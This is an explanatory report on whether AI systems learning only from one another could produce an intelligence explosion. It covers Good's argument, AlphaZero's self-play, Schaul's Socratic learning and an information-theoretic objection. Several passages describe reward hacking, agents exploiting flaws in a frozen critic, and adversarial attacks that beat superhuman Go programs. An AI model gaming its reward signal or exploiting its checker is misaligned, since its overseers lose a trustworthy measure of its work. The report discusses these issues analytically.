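# Could AI systems that learn only from one another produce an intelligence explosion?

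## The question and what counts as a signal from outside

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still, at an increasing pace, until they far surpass human intelligence. The classic statement of the idea is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), an essay by the mathematician Irving John Good that is usually dated to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines" and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good hoped for such a machine, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

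Engineers now call the process behind an intelligence explosion recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Some companies apply the term to any use of AI to help make better models, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job autonomously, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, a September 2026 Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. In the loose sense, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years, since programmers already use one generation of models to write code for the next.

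In a purer version of the idea, people have no part in the training. AI systems can set one another problems, argue, judge the answers and train on the results. Some researchers think such a loop could raise ability without limit. Others think everything a system learns must come from outside it.

### The two arguments

The argument for the loop starts from competition between equals. When one player improves, the others get better practice and improve in turn, so they don't need an outside teacher who stays ahead of them. A strong form of the argument appears in an email from the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI, which a commenter quoted under *An observation on self play*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. According to the email, children find one another's company challenging, and so would a group of superintelligences of comparable ability. It concludes that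 the way to win is "to become more and more intelligent, without bound". The email also claims that self-play gives "something out of nothing", because a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy.

The commenter took the email as evidence of the views of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Sutskever said the method had interested him because it offered a way to create models "using compute only, without data", which matters a great deal if data is the final bottleneck. He said that competition between agents, as researchers had practised it, developed negotiation, strategy and some social skills, but he called it too narrow. He thought researchers had since adopted the idea in other forms, such as debate between models.

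The argument against the loop is that a system that receives only its own output can rearrange what it knows but has nothing to learn from. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) makes one version of this argument precise. If engineers train a model's successor only to reproduce the statistical pattern of the model's text, the best possible successor is an exact copy. Real training uses a finite sample, so the successor drifts away from the copy. This drift may help, do nothing or do harm, because nothing in the procedure turns it into an improvement. According to an older argument from information theory, processing data cannot add information about the world beyond what the data already contained.

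The copying result is sound, but it covers only imitation. A loop that scores its outputs and favours the high-scoring ones does more than imitate, and Zenil and colleagues accept that it can improve. But they ask where the score comes from. Most of the dispute is about that question, and following it requires some knowledge of how developers train a language model.

### How language models learn, and what self-play adds

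A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, developers run the model over a huge body of mostly human writing. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Measured in bits, the penalty is 1 for a probability of one half and 10 for a probability of 1/1,024. The model has to learn grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of arithmetic and programming to lower its average penalty.

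Prediction keeps the model tied to real text, but text is an imperfect guide to what people want from a model. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, adds that prediction alone cannot take a model beyond its training data. So developers follow prediction with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they score well and less likely when they score badly. In a common version, the model answers one problem eight times. Suppose two answers are right and earn 1 point each, and six are wrong and earn 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes the right answers more likely because they scored above the average, and the wrong ones less likely because they scored below it. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, no answer differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

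Reinforcement learning needs only a score, not a worked solution to copy, so it can in principle train a model to surpass the people who wrote its training text. The score might come from human raters, a rule, or a second model trained to predict what raters prefer. A model can also raise its score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure, which is called reward hacking.

Self-play is training in which copies of a system, or other models in the same loop, act as its opponents or teachers or write its problems. In a board game, the program plays both sides, and the result of the game is the score. With language models, a proposer usually writes tasks and a solver attempts them. The verifier is whatever scores the solver's answers.

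*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of such a loop. The proposer writes a batch of questions, and the solver answers each of them several times. The most frequent answer is treated as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with it, the proposer earns 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, less a deduction for near-duplicate questions. A question on which half the answers agree earns the full point, one with 75% agreement earns half a point, and one with complete agreement earns nothing. The proposer thus learns to write questions at the edge of the solver's ability. The solver then trains on the questions of moderate difficulty, earning 1 for each answer that matches the majority and 0 for the rest. The updated pair begins the next round.

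Nobody outside the loop has supplied a question or an answer. Nobody has confirmed that the majority was right, either.

### Five things a loop can draw on

Even a sealed loop, in which AI systems learn only from one another, depends on several different resources, so "something out of nothing" is a loose description of it. Arguments about self-play often fail to distinguish these resources.

*Starting knowledge* is whatever the weights hold when the loop begins. A game-playing program can start from random weights, while a language model starts having already trained on a large part of what people have written. An apparent discovery by a language model may therefore be something it had already learned from that text.

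*Tasks* are what a system practises on, such as positions in a game, exercises from a textbook or questions from a proposer. Models can now produce tasks in almost any quantity, so the optimists' case is easiest to make for this supply.

A *check on answers* separates better answers from worse ones. Schaul holds that feedback gives learning its direction, and that without it a process only modifies itself. The check need not be perfect, but a faulty one will reward bad answers, and a system that learns in a loop for a long time has many chances to find them.

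*Facts about the world* have to be observed. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, and enough thought will show which are good, but thought alone can't establish which candidate won an election or whether a new drug damages the liver. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a self-play system for open-ended tasks, similarly argues that any lasting loop must expose the solver to information that it lacks and can learn, and that more data alone is not enough. In that system, the information comes from documents.

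*Computing power* supplies none of these facts, but it helps a system use the information it already has. The factors of a large number are implicit in the number, as Zenil and colleagues point out, but finding them can still take an enormous amount of computation. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that computation can create new information for a learner with limited computing power. Classical theory seems to imply that the game-playing program AlphaZero learned next to nothing from its own games, a conclusion they reject.

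A loop can have plenty of one of these and very little of another. A Go program has endless tasks and a perfect way to check its results, but it has no information about anything except Go. A model that reads the news all day and grades its own essays has plenty of facts but may have no useful check on its work.

### Is a fixed checker an outside signal?

A fixed checker is a test of correctness that designers build in before training starts, such as the rules of Go, an interpreter that runs code, or a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Many disputes over self-play are about whether a loop with such a checker counts as closed.

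A Go system may generate every game it learns from, but Zenil and colleagues say the loop is not closed "in the relevant sense" because the rules and the winning condition stay fixed outside the model. They treat proof checkers and trusted tests of code in the same way. Schaul draws the boundary elsewhere. His closed system has no inputs or outputs. It contains a learning agent, and an outside observer assesses the agent's performance but cannot pass the assessment back in. His example is a theorem-proving system that contains a proof verifier, a stock of conjectures and a reward of one point for each new verified proof. He supposes that such a system might eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, without any input from outside.

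So the same arrangement counts as closed for Schaul but not for Zenil and colleagues, even though they may agree on everything that happens during training. If a reader takes Go as proof that closed loops can reach superhuman skill, and a critic replies that Go was never closed, they may disagree only about what "closed" means.

Schaul's test is whether anything enters the system after the start, while Zenil and colleagues ask whether something outside the model's control can prove it wrong. A system can meet one condition without meeting the other. Self-play in Go has an independent check even though nothing enters after the start. The model that reads the news and marks its own essays takes in a lot of new information, but nothing independent checks its work.

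From here on, a *closed loop* is a learning process that receives no data or judgements from outside once it has started, though it may contain a fixed checker. An *outside signal* is information that enters the loop after the start and that the loop did not compute itself. A laboratory measurement is an outside signal, and so is a rating that a person gives during training. A proof checker's verdict is not, because the loop computes it from rules it had from the beginning. A model that developers trained on human ratings and froze before the loop started also counts as built in, even though it contains a guess about what people like, not a rule for what is right.

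The term "closed" can mislead, because a closed loop may still contain centuries of human mathematics in its checker or starting weights. "Closed" also doesn't mean "without people". An automated laboratory that ran its own experiments might need no human help, but it would still be open because its results would come from the world.

### Three claims, and how to test them

Good's conclusion is much stronger than most of the evidence that people bring to it, and it helps to separate three claims.

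The weakest claim is that a loop can improve at all. A single clear success establishes it, and games provided one long ago. *G-Zero* (2026) makes the bold claim that language models can improve using only internal feedback, even on open-ended tasks that no fixed checker can mark.

A stronger claim is that the loop keeps improving, and language models have a poor record of this so far. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current self-improvement "consistently saturates". Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero, a proposer-and-solver system of the kind described above, for fifteen rounds on a small model. Its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked in the fourth round and later declined. A result from one small model on one set of problems can't show that every loop must stall, but it does show that early gains are a poor guide to later rounds.

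A loop may keep improving forever and still not improve much. If the first round adds ten points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches twenty points.

Good's argument depends on the strongest claim, that improvement keeps accelerating and extends across most intellectual work. Zenil and colleagues describe the feedback in his argument as second-order, meaning that greater ability has to improve the process that produces ability. This is harder when the improvement must be broad. Chess is a bounded task with a fixed score, but a system that has to improve at everything may also have to improve its own checks. It then needs some protection against treating agreement with itself as proof that it is right.

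Four questions are used to compare each case with these claims: what the designers built in before the start, what entered during training, how far ability rose, and whether the gains grew or shrank from one round to the next. The rise in ability must be measured carefully, because a player that beats its own earlier copies may still lose to an unfamiliar opponent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that self-play can produce brittle competence and that progress in multi-agent games can reverse.

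The same survey finds that games offer unusually clear conditions for studying self-improvement, so this report begins with them. The rules determine who won, and a program can start without any human games. The later cases gradually remove these conditions. Models write programs that an interpreter can run, then answer questions that only a vote or another model can mark, then debate and teach one another, and then train on their own output with no check at all. If gains fade along the way, this order makes it easier to see which missing outside signal was responsible. The last cases reopen the loop to documents, existing code and the experiments of AI research, which is where Good's feedback would have to occur.

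## AlphaZero: learning a game from its rules alone

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete to surround territory. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which skipped the imitation step, starting from random weights and training without human games. Its successor AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are the clearest evidence that a closed loop can produce large improvements, and they are simple enough to show where those improvements came from.

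### One round of training

AlphaGo Zero has two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One is a list of probabilities *p*, with higher values for moves that seem more promising. The other is a number *v* that estimates the outcome for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses both outputs to look ahead. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search hasn't yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the result into the score of every move along the line. At each step, the simulation picks the move with the highest total of average score and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves that the network rates as probable, and it shrinks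 as simulations try the move more often. The simulations therefore start with the moves the network rates as most probable and shift towards those with the best average scores.

Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 50% and a quiet defensive move 5%. The early simulations mostly follow the capture. If the positions a few moves later look bad, the capture's average score drops and more of the simulations go through other moves. By the end, 960 of the 1,600 simulations may have gone through the quiet move. In the basic setting, the search's output *π* gives each move a probability equal to its share of the simulations, so the quiet move gets 60%.

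The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game is over, and the rules determine the winner. Every position from the game now has two labels: the search's probabilities *π*, and the result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p*,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term measures the error in predicting the winner. If the network gave 0.2 to a position that led to a win, the error is 0.8² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search, so in the example training pushes the quiet move up from 5% towards 60%. The adjusted network then guides the search in the next batch of games.

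AlphaGo Zero played these games in batches of 25,000. At regular intervals, a new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. AlphaZero had no such test and always used the latest weights.

### Why the search can teach the network

This loop works because the search usually chooses much stronger moves than the network alone, even though it relies on the network's output. If the network trained on its own suggestions instead, it would have nothing to learn. The network responds to a position in one step, while the search plays out the consequences under the exact rules of the game and compares many evaluations. The search can therefore find that an attractive move fails five moves later. When a line reaches the end of the game, the true result, determined by the rules, replaces the network's estimate. Accurate evaluations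 can then spread backwards from finished games towards the opening.

Search gave the network a large advantage that lasted to the end of training. Researchers measure playing strength in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. After forty days of learning from the search, the network scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it in the final tournament that Silver and colleagues ran, a gap of 2,130 points. Without search, it was slightly weaker than the 2015 version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion.

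The copying argument of Zenil and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to AlphaGo Zero, because the search improves the network's output before the network learns from it. The next section discusses the separate puzzle of how the final weights can seem to hold more than the rules did.

### How far the programs rose

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days and generated 4.9 million games. It overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 in a match with two-hour time controls.

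A second run used a larger network, lasted about forty days and produced 29 million games. By DeepMind's account, it took 21 days to reach the level of AlphaGo Master, a stronger version of AlphaGo that had started from human games and beaten top professionals 60–0 online. At the end of the run, AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, called AlphaGo Zero arguably the strongest Go player in history.

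To test how much the absence of human games mattered, DeepMind also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. That network started better and remained the better predictor of human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored some previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

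In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. They compared the chess copy with Stockfish and the shogi copy with Elmo, both champion programs that people had tuned by hand.

| Game | Program it overtook during training | Time to overtake | Whole run | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
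| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | about 9 hours | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo | 2 hours | about 12 hours | 91.2% of games won against Elmo |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | about 13 days | 61% of games won against AlphaGo Zero |

The hours sound less modest once one counts the hardware. Some 5,000 specialised chips were generating games in parallel.

An earlier version of the work, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), reported a chess match of 100 games at one minute per move, of which AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The later match is better evidence because it had ten times as many games and gave each side three hours per game. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one that used a strong library of opening moves.

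### Where the gains slowed

The rating curves rise steeply at first and then more slowly. AlphaGo Lee's rating was 3,739 and Master's was 4,858. AlphaGo Zero gained the 1,119 points between them within its first 21 days, an average of at least 53 points a day over that range. In the remaining 19 days it gained only another 327 points, or about 17 a day. These rates are rough because DeepMind measured progress during training at a faster pace of play than in the final tournament, but the slowdown is far too large for that difference to explain.

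Chess shows the same pattern. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. In the final match it scored 57.5%, counting a draw as half a win, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points. More than half of its training therefore took it from level with Stockfish to modestly ahead.

A curve can flatten without learning having failed. Specialists believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, so even a perfect player couldn't often beat a very good one, and Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the scale. Every such game also has a best possible strategy, and a player has less left to improve as it approaches that strategy. In Go, the slowdown might also reflect the size of the network or the training schedule, which makes smaller adjustments later in the run. DeepMind's two runs differed in both network size and training length, so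 comparing them can't separate these causes.

The loop also never improved its own way of learning, a step that Good's argument requires. People made those improvements between runs. When DeepMind replaced AlphaGo's older network design with a newer one, playing strength rose by over 600 points, and merging its two networks into one added around 600 more. AlphaGo Zero could not have made either change itself. The closest thing to an exception was a small adjustment before the forty-day run, when an automatic procedure retuned the search settings using the network from the three-day run.

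### What the rules supplied

AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn from, but it had the rules of Go, which gave it a perfect simulator. The program could work out exactly which position would follow any move, with very little computation, and it did so 1,600 times before each move it played. The rules also determined the winner of every finished game beyond dispute.

Because the game has two sides, AlphaZero could also play against a copy of itself, which gave it an opponent of about its own strength. The outcome therefore stayed in doubt throughout training, and no one had to design a curriculum.

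Silver and colleagues also list two other pieces of knowledge they built into AlphaGo Zero, that the board is a grid and that a Go position is equivalent when rotated or reflected. The second mattered little, since AlphaZero did not use it and still played slightly better than AlphaGo Zero.

Few problems outside games have all these advantages. Computer programs and formal proofs come closest. But a proof checker doesn't measure whether a theorem was worth proving, and a theorem doesn't get harder as the prover improves, so a person or a program has to keep choosing new ones. Engineers have good simulators for some physical systems, such as the flow of air over a wing, but these are approximations that people fitted to measurements. There is no simulator for a court case or a new drug that one could trust for thousands of steps, and it may take years to find out whether a decision was right,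 if anyone ever does.

In 2017 Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques might help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. DeepMind later made a famous advance in predicting the shapes of proteins, but its program, AlphaFold, learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades. It needed this data because it had no equivalent of a game's rules to learn from.

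### When beating the last version is not progress

Self-play can go wrong even in games. Elo ratings place players on a single scale, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. But in non-transitive games, of which rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example, C can beat A.

If a rock-paper-scissors learner starts by always throwing rock and trains against its latest copy, it will learn to throw paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it in every game and would easily pass a test like AlphaGo Zero's 55% threshold, but after three rounds the learner is back where it began.

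The usual remedy is to train the learner against a varied population of earlier versions and other players, rather than only its latest copy. If its opponents throw rock, paper and scissors equally often, no throw has an advantage, so the learner has no reason to keep cycling through them.

Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that many real games have both levels of skill and cycles, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. They picture such a game as a spinning top, with skill as its height and the variety of cycles at each level of skill as its width. The shape is narrow at both ends, because the worst players are bad in much the same way and few strategies survive among the best. The middle is wide because it contains many styles, each of which beats some and loses to others, so a learner there can keep changing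 style without improving. A population helps if it is large enough to cover the styles at one level, because a player that beats all of them must have reached a higher level. DeepMind took this approach with AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. It trained a league of players, including some whose only task was to find weaknesses in the others.

AlphaGo Zero seems to have avoided the worst of this. Silver and colleagues report smooth progress, without the oscillations that earlier research had led them to expect. The network trained on the most recent 500,000 games, which covered twenty batches, so it wasn't adapting only to the latest batch. The matches against AlphaGo Lee and Master also show that it wasn't only learning to beat itself. But those matches tested it against strong, conventional play, and later researchers tried other kinds.

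### Simple strategies that beat superhuman programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly through self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

Human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. To beat KataGo, it lured the program into building a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the trick also worked on other superhuman programs. This is a cycle of the kind described above, in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo.

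Self-play offers an obvious explanation. A sensible opponent has little reason to play the strange moves that lead to such a ring, so two copies of a strong program will seldom reach these positions, and the network's evaluation of them goes almost untested. The rules would have exposed the mistake at once if the games had reached these positions, but even a perfect check can correct only the errors that occur during self-play.

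Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences against these attacks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One added hand-built examples of the dangerous positions to KataGo's training, another alternated between training attackers and training KataGo against them, and the third replaced the network with one of a different design. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found other variations on the same ring.

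These programs still easily beat any person who plays normally, but the failure matters for a claim about general intelligence. Go is a tiny world with fixed rules, and a few years of work aimed at one known weakness did not remove it. A larger world would contain many more situations that a system playing against itself never encounters.

### David Silver's wager

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, now intends to apply the approach beyond games. He left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Investors put $1.1 billion into the company in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*).

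Silver regards large language models as fundamentally limited because they depend on human knowledge. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes him as wanting an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Huang and Lin, writing for one of his investors in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, go further and promise a system with no pre-training, which would learn everything through its own experience, "from elementary motor skills to profound intellectual breakthroughs".

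AlphaZero supports part of this. It showed that human examples can be unnecessary, and the comparison with the human-trained network suggests that they can even hold a learner back. But AlphaZero was given the rules, which defined the world it learned in. Silver's learner also needs a world to learn in, and he has revealed little about it. In an April 2026 Wired interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he proposed placing agents inside simulations, where they could learn to achieve goals and collaborate with one another, but he was guarded about what those simulations would look like. Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence*, a page by another of his investors, mentions "engineering environments" in its description of the method without elaborating.

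The missing detail, where the simulation comes from, determines whether the loop can stay closed. If people write the simulation in advance, it can, but the agents can learn only about the simulated world, including the programmers' mistakes. A powerful search is good at finding such mistakes, and may produce a bridge design that stands up only because the simulator overstates the strength of steel. If the agents instead build their model by acting in the real world and observing the results, they can correct such errors, but the loop is then open.

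In his earlier writing, Silver leaned towards the second option. In April 2025 he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called for agents that learn continually from their own experience over months or years. According to The Decoder's summary, their proposal centres on world models, which are simulations an agent uses to predict the consequences of its actions. Sutton, who has since founded his own company, doubts that any simulation can stand in for the world. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes his view that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so every approximation needs constant updating. If he is right, AlphaZero's method can't reach superintelligence inside a simulation that is never updated, even though it worked well for board games, whose rules are fixed.

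Silver's hires hint at his plans. Wojciech Czarnecki, whose paper compared games to spinning tops, will oversee the company's science team. At DeepMind he worked on AlphaStar and on teams of agents that learned to play capture the flag in a three-dimensional video game. Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning, was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Kahn infers that Ineffable will try to automate part of its own research in the same way. AlphaZero's learning algorithm stayed fixed while its play improved, so a system that could rewrite its own learning algorithm would come much closer to the feedback Good described.

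## Can a closed system gain anything new? Schaul's argument and the information objection

The rules of a game defined AlphaZero's entire environment. Schaul, who works at Google DeepMind, asks how far a closed system could get in language, in which people express most of what they know. In a 2024 position paper, he argues that an agent in a closed system can in principle master any ability its designers want, as long as three conditions hold. The paper reports no experiments and does not consider what is feasible in the near term. The main objection is that a theorem from information theory seems to rule out learning from oneself. The theorem is true, so the dispute is about what exactly it rules out.

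### Socratic learning

The observer outside Schaul's closed system can measure the agent's performance by watching it work or by testing a copy of it. Those measurements can't enter the system, so the agent has to learn from a proxy for them, such as a reward function or a critic that the designers installed at the start.

Schaul calls the process self-improvement when the agent's outputs shape what it later learns from and its performance rises. A robot's outputs are movements and its inputs are camera images, so it needs a physical world to turn movements into images. An agent that works in language has inputs and outputs of the same kind, so it can learn directly from its own answers. He calls the language case *Socratic learning*, after Socrates, who sought knowledge by questioning people.

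Schaul asks the reader to imagine Socrates and a growing circle of disciples deliberating without interruption for thousands of years, and to consider what knowledge and wisdom they would have produced by now.

The picture is attractive because people do learn by arguing. But each philosopher brought a lifetime of watching ships, plagues and politics, and they could go on drawing lessons from those memories for a very long time. A language model's starting weights play the same role as those memories. The thought experiment therefore helps us imagine what talk might add to rich experience, but it is a poor guide to what talk could achieve alone.

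### Feedback, coverage and scale

Feedback is the condition Schaul finds most difficult. The stand-in has to carry enough information to learn from and agree with what the observer wants, both at the start and after long training. If a critic slightly overrates long answers, the agent will learn to write long answers, and further training will make them longer. Reinforcement learning uses feedback to correct behaviour but doesn't correct the feedback itself, so the designers have to get the feedback right in advance, including for answers unlike any they have seen.

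The agent also needs coverage, meaning its practice must keep reaching every kind of situation the observer cares about. Good feedback can't guarantee this, because even a critic that always ranks the better of two answers higher can't help with an answer the agent never tries. KataGo's inability to recognize the danger of large rings of stones was a failure of coverage. Practice also tends to narrow over time. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists loss of diversity among the main hazards of training models in a loop on their own output.

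The remaining condition is scale, meaning enough computing power and memory. Schaul notes that with enough of both, even fairly simple reinforcement learning algorithms have solved problems once thought out of reach. He expects computing power to keep growing, so he treats this condition as a temporary obstacle and sets it aside.

Schaul says that no current method of training language models provides sufficient feedback for Socratic learning. Next-token prediction rewards only resemblance to existing text. Human ratings match people's wishes by definition, but a system that needs a steady supply of them isn't closed. Designers can close the system by training a model to imitate the raters and then freezing it, but the agent can exploit the frozen model's mistakes. That model is least reliable on unfamiliar answers, which are the ones a fast-improving agent would produce.

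Work from 2026 suggests that he would have to say much the same now. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* calls internal verification "fragile" and reports that models often fail to correct an error even when told where it is. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes a judge model that had to infer its marking criteria from a conversation instead of using a fixed list. Its criteria drifted, so its judgements got worse even though the answers stayed the same. This is much less of a problem in mathematics and programming, where answers can be tested by a fixed checker that can't drift.

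### A closed search for a famous proof

Schaul's worked example is the theorem-proving system whose observer wants only a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A program called Lean checks the proofs, and the agent earns points by proving statements in a collection *C* of theorems and conjectures. The system also has an initially empty collection, *L*, for lemmas, which are smaller results that help to prove larger ones.

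At first the agent proves only the easy statements. Suppose thirty harder ones all depend on the same awkward inequality. If the agent formulates the inequality, proves it once and stores it in *L*, all thirty become easier to prove. With practice the agent gets better at breaking theorems into parts and writing reusable lemmas, so it can prove a growing share of *C*. In Schaul's story, its proved results eventually include the Riemann hypothesis, and the observer stops the system.

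Only statements in *C* earn points, which prevents the agent from scoring forever with trivial statements of its own, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3. But the observer cares about only one of the proofs that count towards the score, so the agent could still pile up points in branches of mathematics that never lead towards the prime numbers.

Another problem with the example is that a program can succeed in principle without learning anything. If a proof exists in Lean's formal language, the program can find it by writing out every possible string of symbols and checking each one. This is infeasible in practice, because an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Learning is valuable here because it can find the proof in a feasible time. So in the case where a closed loop has the best feedback, the most important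 condition is scale, which Schaul sets aside. He acknowledges in a note that mathematics is not fully representative, because a verifier avoids most of the difficulty with feedback.

### Many small games

For the rest of language, Schaul proposes *language games*, a term he takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them. Schaul defines a language game as a set of rules, expressible in code, for an interaction involving one or more players who read and write language. Each player gets a numerical score at the end. Examples include debates, negotiations, and contests in which one model tries to trick another into breaking its rules. Playing such a game produces new text to train on and a score that serves as feedback.

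The definition covers any interactive way of producing data with a usable score, which is so broad that, by Schaul's own account, the case for such games is almost a tautology. His more substantial claim is that many narrow games will work better than one general game. Nobody knows how to write a scoring rule for wisdom, but it is easy to write one for a negotiation in which two players divide goods they value differently. A system could play thousands of such games, and a scheduler could decide which to play next.

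The scheduler also needs a judge, which Schaul calls a *meta-critic*. The meta-critic's task is easier than marking individual answers, because it only has to decide whether a game does more good than harm, and it can wait until the agent has played for a while. It might keep a game if the agent then does better on a separate set of test tasks.

This helps because the feedback can be less precise. But someone has to choose the test tasks, and a system that selects games by their effect on those tasks will eventually exploit whatever the tasks fail to measure. Schaul recognises a version of this problem. If the agent also invents its own games, there is no well-defined score for choosing among them, and he leaves open whether a rough proxy such as the speed of learning would be enough. He adds that people who build a superintelligence will almost surely want to keep checking it and intervening,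 which would open the system.

Wen, Wan and Zhang (2025) develop the proposal further in *Language Games as the Pathway to Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They warn of a "data reproduction trap", in which each round's training data are so similar to the last round's that the model only recombines what it knows. Their remedy is to keep changing the players' roles, the rewards and the rules. They measure success by the average distance between the data of successive rounds, but this measures only how much the data change, so a loop that produced a different kind of nonsense each round would score well. Their most ambitious version invites people all over the world to join the games, so it is no longer a closed system.

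### The information objection

The theorem behind the objection is the *data processing inequality*. If one thing can affect a third only through a second, the third can't contain more information about the first than the second does. For a model that learns only from another model, this means

I(world; model 2) ≤ I(world; model 1).

"World" stands for any set of facts that were uncertain before anyone looked. "Model 1" is the state of a model trained on real data, and "model 2" is the state of a successor trained only on model 1's output. The letter I stands for *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula is I(*A*; *B*) = H(*A*) − H(*A* | *B*), where H(*A*) is the initial uncertainty about *A* and H(*A* | *B*) is the uncertainty that remains once *B* is known. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice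 among eight equally likely options has three.

Suppose a ship has sunk in one of eight equally likely bays. Model 1 has read a reliable report that rules out four of them. This reduces the uncertainty from three bits to two, so model 1 has one bit of information about the wreck's location. It then writes a million pages about the wreck, and model 2 studies them all. Model 2 can gain at most one bit, and it will gain less if the pages leave out what the report found. It may confidently name a single bay, but it will be right no more often than someone who picks at random from the remaining four.

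The proof is short. The information that both models together hold about the world can be added up in two ways:

I(world; model 1) + I(world; model 2 | model 1) = I(world; model 2) + I(world; model 1 | model 2).

The second term on the left is the information about the world that model 2 adds once model 1 is known. It is zero because all of model 2's information about the world came through model 1. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(world; model 2) can't be larger than I(world; model 1).

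The same limit applies to every later generation. Choosing words partly at random doesn't help the models get past it, because the random numbers have no connection with the wreck. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* makes this argument about self-training loops and adds that each generation usually loses some information, because it learns from a finite sample and makes errors.

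This limit holds only if model 2 learns about the world solely through model 1. If a diver also reports to model 2, that report is a second path from the world, and model 1 no longer sets the limit. A built-in checker can be a second path too. For example, a frozen model of human ratings contains facts about people that the language model's weights may lack, and the language model can pick them up during training. For a loop, "model 1" must therefore mean everything inside the system at the start, including the checker and any stock of tasks. With that definition, the inequality means that a closed system can never hold more information about the world than it held when it closed.

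### What the theorem does not count

The number 8051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. In information theory, the number gives complete information about its prime factors, because only one pair of primes has this product, so H(factors | 8051) is zero. Yet few people who see the number know the factors. They have to work them out, for instance by dividing by each prime in turn until the twenty-third, 83, divides exactly.

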